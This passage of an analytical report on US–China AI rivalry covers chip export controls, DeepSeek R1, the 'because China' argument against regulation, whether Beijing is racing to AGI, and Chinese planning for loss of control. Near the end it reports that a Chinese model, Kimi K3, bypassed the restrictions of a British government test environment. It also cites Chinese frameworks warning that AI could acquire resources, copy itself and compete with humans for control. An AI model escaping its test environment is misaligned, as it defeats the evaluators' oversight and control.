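Ding rejects this reasoning, at least for military power. He told Costigan that the Biden administration was too concerned with stopping China from building the "biggest and baddest" autonomous weapon. Armed forces took decades to absorb electricity, and he expects AI to spread just as gradually through logistics, intelligence and targeting. On this view, a broad supply of AI engineers matters more than a short lead in the best models. Ding also fears a repeat of the Cold War "missile gap", when belief in an imaginary Soviet lead caused wasted spending and an arms race.

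Others argue that the controls help China in the long run. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* says they led China to intensify its heavily subsidised chip development, which could produce technology that overtakes today's best. The paper accepts that denying China the most advanced chips makes sense for national security, but objects to relying on controls without a US industrial policy.

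A third, practical objection is that AI technology is "too diffuse and fast-moving to contain", as Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes it. Chips are easier to contain than ideas or software, but companies can smuggle them or rent them abroad.

### What DeepSeek's R1 showed

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Nover wrote in *What DeepSeek means for the US-China AI war* that it appeared to match the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. On 27 January Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, 17 percent of its total and then the largest one-day loss of any company, according to the Reuters Institute's *What DeepSeek may mean for the future of journalism and generative AI*. Williams (2025) writes in *Winning the Defining Contest* that narratives of American leadership in AI "collapsed".

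Much of the shock came from a misunderstanding of the widely repeated figure of about $5.5 million. This was the market price of the computing time for the final training of V3, an earlier DeepSeek model on which R1 was based. It left out R1's own training and the cost of the company's cluster of chips.

R1 is also weaker evidence against the controls than it first seemed. DeepSeek had trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a chip with slower connections that Nvidia designed to stay within the 2022 limits, and its engineers worked hard to make up for the slower connections. Their success shows that the first rules were too loose and that good engineering can replace some missing hardware, but not that a Chinese company could have done the same without American chips.

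### Where the controls stand in late 2026

In 2025 the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes an arrangement that routed the chips through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that conceding the Chinese market would be a disservice to America.

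Beijing was reluctant to import Nvidia's H200 chips. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that a senior US official told Congress in July 2026 that H200 exports to China had so far been "minimal". China admitted a limited number in August under case-by-case import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent had to keep most of their US-approved allowance outside the mainland. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher cited by Technopolis News, thinks Beijing would rather create demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware.

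Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China in its third quarter, then stopped shipping them. The company announced this on 17 November, a day after the Commerce Department filed a much broader rule.

The new rule took effect on 19 November and targets Chinese companies that use American chips in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its main requirements:

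- Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China.
- They also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because of the risk that buyers will divert them. Qualifying American-owned customers there are exempt.
- Chip factories have fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer falls outside the controls.

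The rule addresses a large gap in the earlier controls. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of having been trained on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which American companies are barred from selling to China, and that some of this training may have taken place in data centres abroad. If so, both sides of the debate are partly right. The controls leaked badly, but Chinese developers worked hard to get American hardware, which suggests that domestic chips were not yet adequate for training the best models. The rule took effect only two and a half weeks ago, so it is too early to tell whether it will slow them down.

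### The gap between American and Chinese models

As of early December 2026, the strongest public models are American. The best Chinese models, which anyone can download, are some months behind. Leading American companies also have stronger unreleased models, so comparing public models probably understates their lead.

People describe this gap differently. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China is "trailing substantially", in a clip that Brookings played on its podcast in June 2026. The Carnegie Endowment wrote that same month that China had "largely caught up". A lag of months fits Carnegie's description better, given that American companies dominated the field when ChatGPT appeared and that China's access to the best chips has been restricted since 2022.

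How much those months matter depends on the kind of race the two countries are in. The Council on Foreign Relations observes that Americans tend to define it as a race to AGI, in which a small lead could be decisive. If Ding is right that countries gain power by spreading technology through their economies, a Chinese factory loses little by using a model that is months behind the world's best.

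## AI safety and the argument that regulation would let China win

American technology companies and politicians often cite competition with China as a reason not to regulate AI. Costigan has disputed this reasoning in her newsletter since at least March 2025. In full, the argument has four steps:

1. The country that builds AGI first will gain a decisive and lasting advantage.
2. China is racing to build it.
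3. Regulation would slow American companies.
4. The United States must therefore not regulate AI.

The last step also holds only if a delay would do more harm than regulation prevents. That is a large assumption for AGI, because a system powerful enough to settle a contest between superpowers could do enormous damage if its makers lost control of it.

Companies used a simpler version of this argument before AGI became a concern in Washington. Transformer reports that Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting work on facial recognition would make Americans fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

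People also use China to argue against slowing AI research. Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots* calls this the "Because China" argument and quotes a Microsoft executive who did not believe Chinese institutions would slow down just because Americans did.

### The American Edge ads

The subtitle of Costigan's *Why Do We Need AGI?* gives the political right's answer, "Because China". The piece dates from March 2025, since it describes the Paris AI Action Summit, held that February, as "last month". It opens with an advertisement she saw on a flight to New York. The American Edge Project, a Meta-backed group that campaigns against technology regulation and antitrust enforcement, paid for the ad.

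American Edge began in 2019 as a non-profit and set up an affiliated foundation, which lets it raise money without naming all its donors. Ten digital rights and transparency organisations soon called for it to disband. They said Meta already had enough representation and did not need an outside group to speak for it without disclosing its funding.

In one ad, a man named Edward says AI has strengthened his small coffee company in Seattle, but he doesn't explain how. He then warns that some politicians are "creating unnecessary fear about AI" that will help China. Costigan doubts that a coffee seller worries so much about Chinese AI. She presumes he means the few politicians who have called for some oversight of AI. Another ad moves from fighter jets and uplifting music to a red screen and the photograph of a man facing tanks in Beijing in 1989.

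Costigan thinks AI executives such as Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg have a financial incentive to vilify China. She says they tell investors and politicians that they need more money to build AGI and that America must control it at all costs, though they cannot define it. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that supports her. In 2017 Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

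However, a warning can be true even if a company profits from it, so exposing the motive does not refute the argument. Motives also explain less than they seem to, since companies with opposite interests invoke China. Anthropic cites competition with China to support export controls on chips, while Nvidia cites it to oppose them.

### Who would control the result

Costigan's better argument does not depend on anyone's motives. If the companies block regulation, she writes, control of what they build will go to "one or two billionaires who may or may not have a blue passport" instead of the US government. The argument applies even if AGI is decisive and China is racing for it, because an American company's success gives the United States control only if the government can direct the company.

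She overstates the point somewhat. American companies must still follow American law, and the government can influence them through contracts and export rules. But officials can use those powers well only if they know what a company has built. They learn this partly through the testing and disclosure rules that American Edge and its allies oppose.

In December 2025 Costigan described China as AI firms' "preferred excuse" for playing down safety, and asked whether "but China" would remain a strong enough argument as the risks became clearer. The following spring, the argument delayed a US executive order on AI security and may have weakened it, but did not stop it. *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan 2026) recounts how President Trump cancelled the signing hours before the ceremony, saying that the United States was leading China and he did not want to get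 in the way of that lead. About two weeks later, on 2 June, he signed a version with voluntary government testing 30 days before a model's release, instead of 90.

### Did regulation slow China's AI?

Costigan's two pieces on the "because China" argument focus more on motives and control than on whether regulation slows AI development. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, writes that China has had the world's most burdensome AI regulations for four years and has largely caught up with the United States in that time.

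Before releasing a generative model to the public, a company must screen its training data and ask the model thousands of questions on sensitive political and social topics. The model must answer at least 90 percent of them "correctly". At first these requirements slowed Chinese companies down. Some waited several months for approval, while others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. The best Chinese models were already far behind when the Interim Measures took effect in mid-2023, and the gap seemed likely to widen, but it narrowed.

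Sheehan does not claim that regulation caused this. He gives more weight to China's researchers and to the engineering resources of large companies such as Alibaba. He also thinks the regulators limited the burden of regulation by issuing narrow rules quickly and leaving details to technical standards, which companies help shape. Years of meetings with companies taught officials how the technology works, and enforcement became more reasonable.

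China's record therefore disproves the strong claim that a country cannot regulate AI heavily and still compete. But China might have caught up sooner without the rules, and a country that is behind can copy methods the leader had to invent. The Interim Measures also cover only public services, so developers can train and improve a model before they seek approval, and a law that restricted training itself could slow them more.

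The main American proposals are much lighter. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require the biggest companies to disclose what they ban their models from doing, publish a safety policy and refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers. The post estimates that such rules add only 1 to 2 percent to costs. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* disputes this figure, arguing that it holds only if companies can keep the work of hiring evaluators and running tests strictly separate.

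Zuckerberg worries about time more than money. Pixel Envy's *The U.S. Anti-China Tech Protectionism Racket From a Middle Power* quotes a recent essay in which he warned that any policy that slows American releases "even by a month" could add significant risk. By that standard, even the June order might be too strict. But the best Chinese models are several months behind, so a month's delay would reduce the American lead without ending it.

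### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

Costigan challenged the second step of the argument in *AGI Later, AI Prudence Now*, published on 24 March 2026. She wrote in its subtitle that Beijing "is not on board with the race to AGI, however defined". China had released its 15th Five-Year Plan that month, and she and Graham Webster edited DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, a collection of specialists' responses to the plan.

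The plan says China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. The consultancy thinks the word "explore" suggests that Beijing is not convinced that building ever larger models is the only way to reach AGI.

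Even the reference to AGI is open to dispute. A commenter on *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, notes that Chinese AI plans have used the same phrase since 2017 and that "general-purpose artificial intelligence" may be a better translation.

Other evidence supports Costigan. Transformer points out that the AI+ plan of August 2025 mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, and that the government has not tried to centralise computing power, as a serious state-led AGI project would require. According to The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025), most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent.

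ChinaTalk's *Is China racing to develop AGI?* presents the dispute as a conversation between a believer and a sceptic. The believer cites AGI initiatives by the governments of Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong. The sceptic replies that when the industry ministry made AGI a focus of its funding, the projects aimed for data centres with 1,024 AI chips, a tiny number by American standards. The ministry had also grouped AGI with the metaverse.

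The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington research institute, argues from the same policies that Beijing instead treats frontier breakthroughs and diffusion as inseparable parts of one strategy. It cites the AI+ plan and a June 2025 industry ministry meeting that tied the most advanced models to industrial upgrading and to milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. The AI+ plan never mentions AGI, so this interpretation depends on treating support for advanced models as support for AGI.

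*Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), finds that China is pursuing general AI by several routes. In one example from CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development*, researchers set up an institute in Wuhan in 2022 to build a "large-scale social simulator", with the city as a test bed. The sceptics, who tend to look for large data centres, would miss such projects if they counted only the chips used for language models.

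The evidence for a race is stronger for Chinese companies than for the government. Thompson (2026) writes in *How China Thinks About AI* that experts are becoming less certain that China is not "AGI-pilled", meaning committed to building AI that outperforms human experts across fields. A leaked transcript of an investor meeting in May 2026 shows that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is devoted to building AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese firms take AGI and self-improving AI more seriously than most people believe, though he called himself an outlier. He said the firms see themselves as fast followers who can build on American alignment and security work.

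These ambitions have had much less money behind them. Transformer notes that Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

The best reply to Costigan is that there can be a race without a state programme, as long as Chinese companies want AGI, remain a few months behind and would keep going if American companies paused. This holds even if she is right about Beijing, because the government can leave the pursuit of AGI to companies and support them later. Sheehan doubts that Chinese leaders share the American fixation on AGI, but he told Thompson that the two countries are in a real prisoner's dilemma, in which each might prefer that both slow down but fears slowing down alone.

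### Would AGI be decisive?

A close race matters most if the winner gains a permanent advantage, which Sheehan doubts. Treasury Secretary Bessent has argued that a superintelligent China could destroy America's cyber and nuclear capabilities, but Sheehan says nuclear security specialists find that idea very hard to accept. Asia Society adds that AI progress is continuous and that no single threshold makes a country all-powerful. Costigan's complaint that executives cannot define AGI is another reason to doubt that such a threshold exists.

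A lead can matter even if it isn't decisive. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned in September that advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI could pose serious risks to the country's critical infrastructure. Those who want America to stay ahead can reasonably cite his warning, but it doesn't show whether safety rules would end America's lead.

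### What China does about loss of control

Costigan's title also credits Beijing with "AI Prudence Now". China's plans for AI that escapes human control give that claim some support, though they are mostly principles, guidelines and speeches.

The China AI Safety and Development Association launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris summit where Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could "kill" the AI industry. It describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the association's main job is to represent China abroad.

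The association links Tsinghua University, state-backed research centres and bodies under the industry ministry. Unlike the British and American institutes, it does not appear to be set up to test frontier models. Some of its members run their own tests, for example of whether a model could advise users on making dangerous chemicals, but the quality of this work is sometimes unclear. The association's exact relationship with the government is also unclear.

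The Straits Times reports that a safety framework released under the CAC's guidance in September 2024 said no one could rule out future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden "leap" in intelligence. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Beijing has since warned that AI may show a "self-accelerating trend".

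In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents, which carry out complex tasks with little supervision. Under the guidelines, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

Xi Jinping raised the subject himself at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July. In DigiChina's specialist forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS says the speech contains Xi's first known mention of "loss of control" as a risk specific to AI. She is not sure he means what Western safety researchers mean by the phrase, because Chinese officials also use "control" for political control and cybersecurity. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a subtle shift towards safety as Chinese models approach the frontier, but says China still places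 only modest requirements on the underlying models.

This evidence complicates Costigan's position. Officials who plan for a sudden leap in machine intelligence take something like AGI seriously, even if they are not racing to build it. The evidence also limits what Americans can learn from China's success under regulation. China's most demanding tests check whether a chatbot gives acceptable answers, and a country could put thousands of models through them without learning whether any would escape human control. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed the restrictions of a British government test environment.

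Thorbecke writes that Beijing has also dismissed some foreign warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. Chinese advocates of caution therefore face their own version of the argument Costigan attacks. Transformer reports that one participant at the 2025 World AI Conference said America's declared race for "global dominance" made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

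### China's bid to shape global rules

Costigan's *China's Vision for World Order*, published by ChinaFile on 7 December 2023, opens with a "triumphant" Xi addressing foreign leaders that October on the tenth anniversary of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's global infrastructure programme. Xi unveiled his Global AI Governance Initiative at the same gathering. According to the China Media Project, Beijing sees spreading its AI technology and rules abroad as a way to advance its diplomatic and geopolitical aims.

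China announced a Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, and a year later Xi announced a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China’s AI governance offensive* counts 29 founding signatories, including Russia, Pakistan, Malaysia and Indonesia. Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes over five years.

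The Strategist considers these efforts largely self-serving and wants democracies to strengthen AI governance together before China can write the global rules, which makes competition with China a reason to regulate. A government needs standards of its own if it wants others to adopt them, and American Edge's argument leaves Washington with few standards to offer.

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China finds Beijing's offer more attractive than most of its earlier attempts at technology governance, but wants a broader range of countries to join before she calls it a success. In her own, similarly cautious contribution to the DigiChina forum, Costigan writes that American policymakers are likely to dismiss Xi's language about respecting diverse civilisations, but that they are not its intended audience. China's promise to include poorer countries in the AI economy probably appeals more to governments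 that have no leading AI companies of their own.

Costigan doubts that China would keep such promises when they conflict with its politics. Taiwan is developing a language model trained on its own government data, traditional Chinese characters and the languages of its ethnic minorities, partly to depend less on Chinese models. She finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that project, even though it often calls for respect for other cultures.
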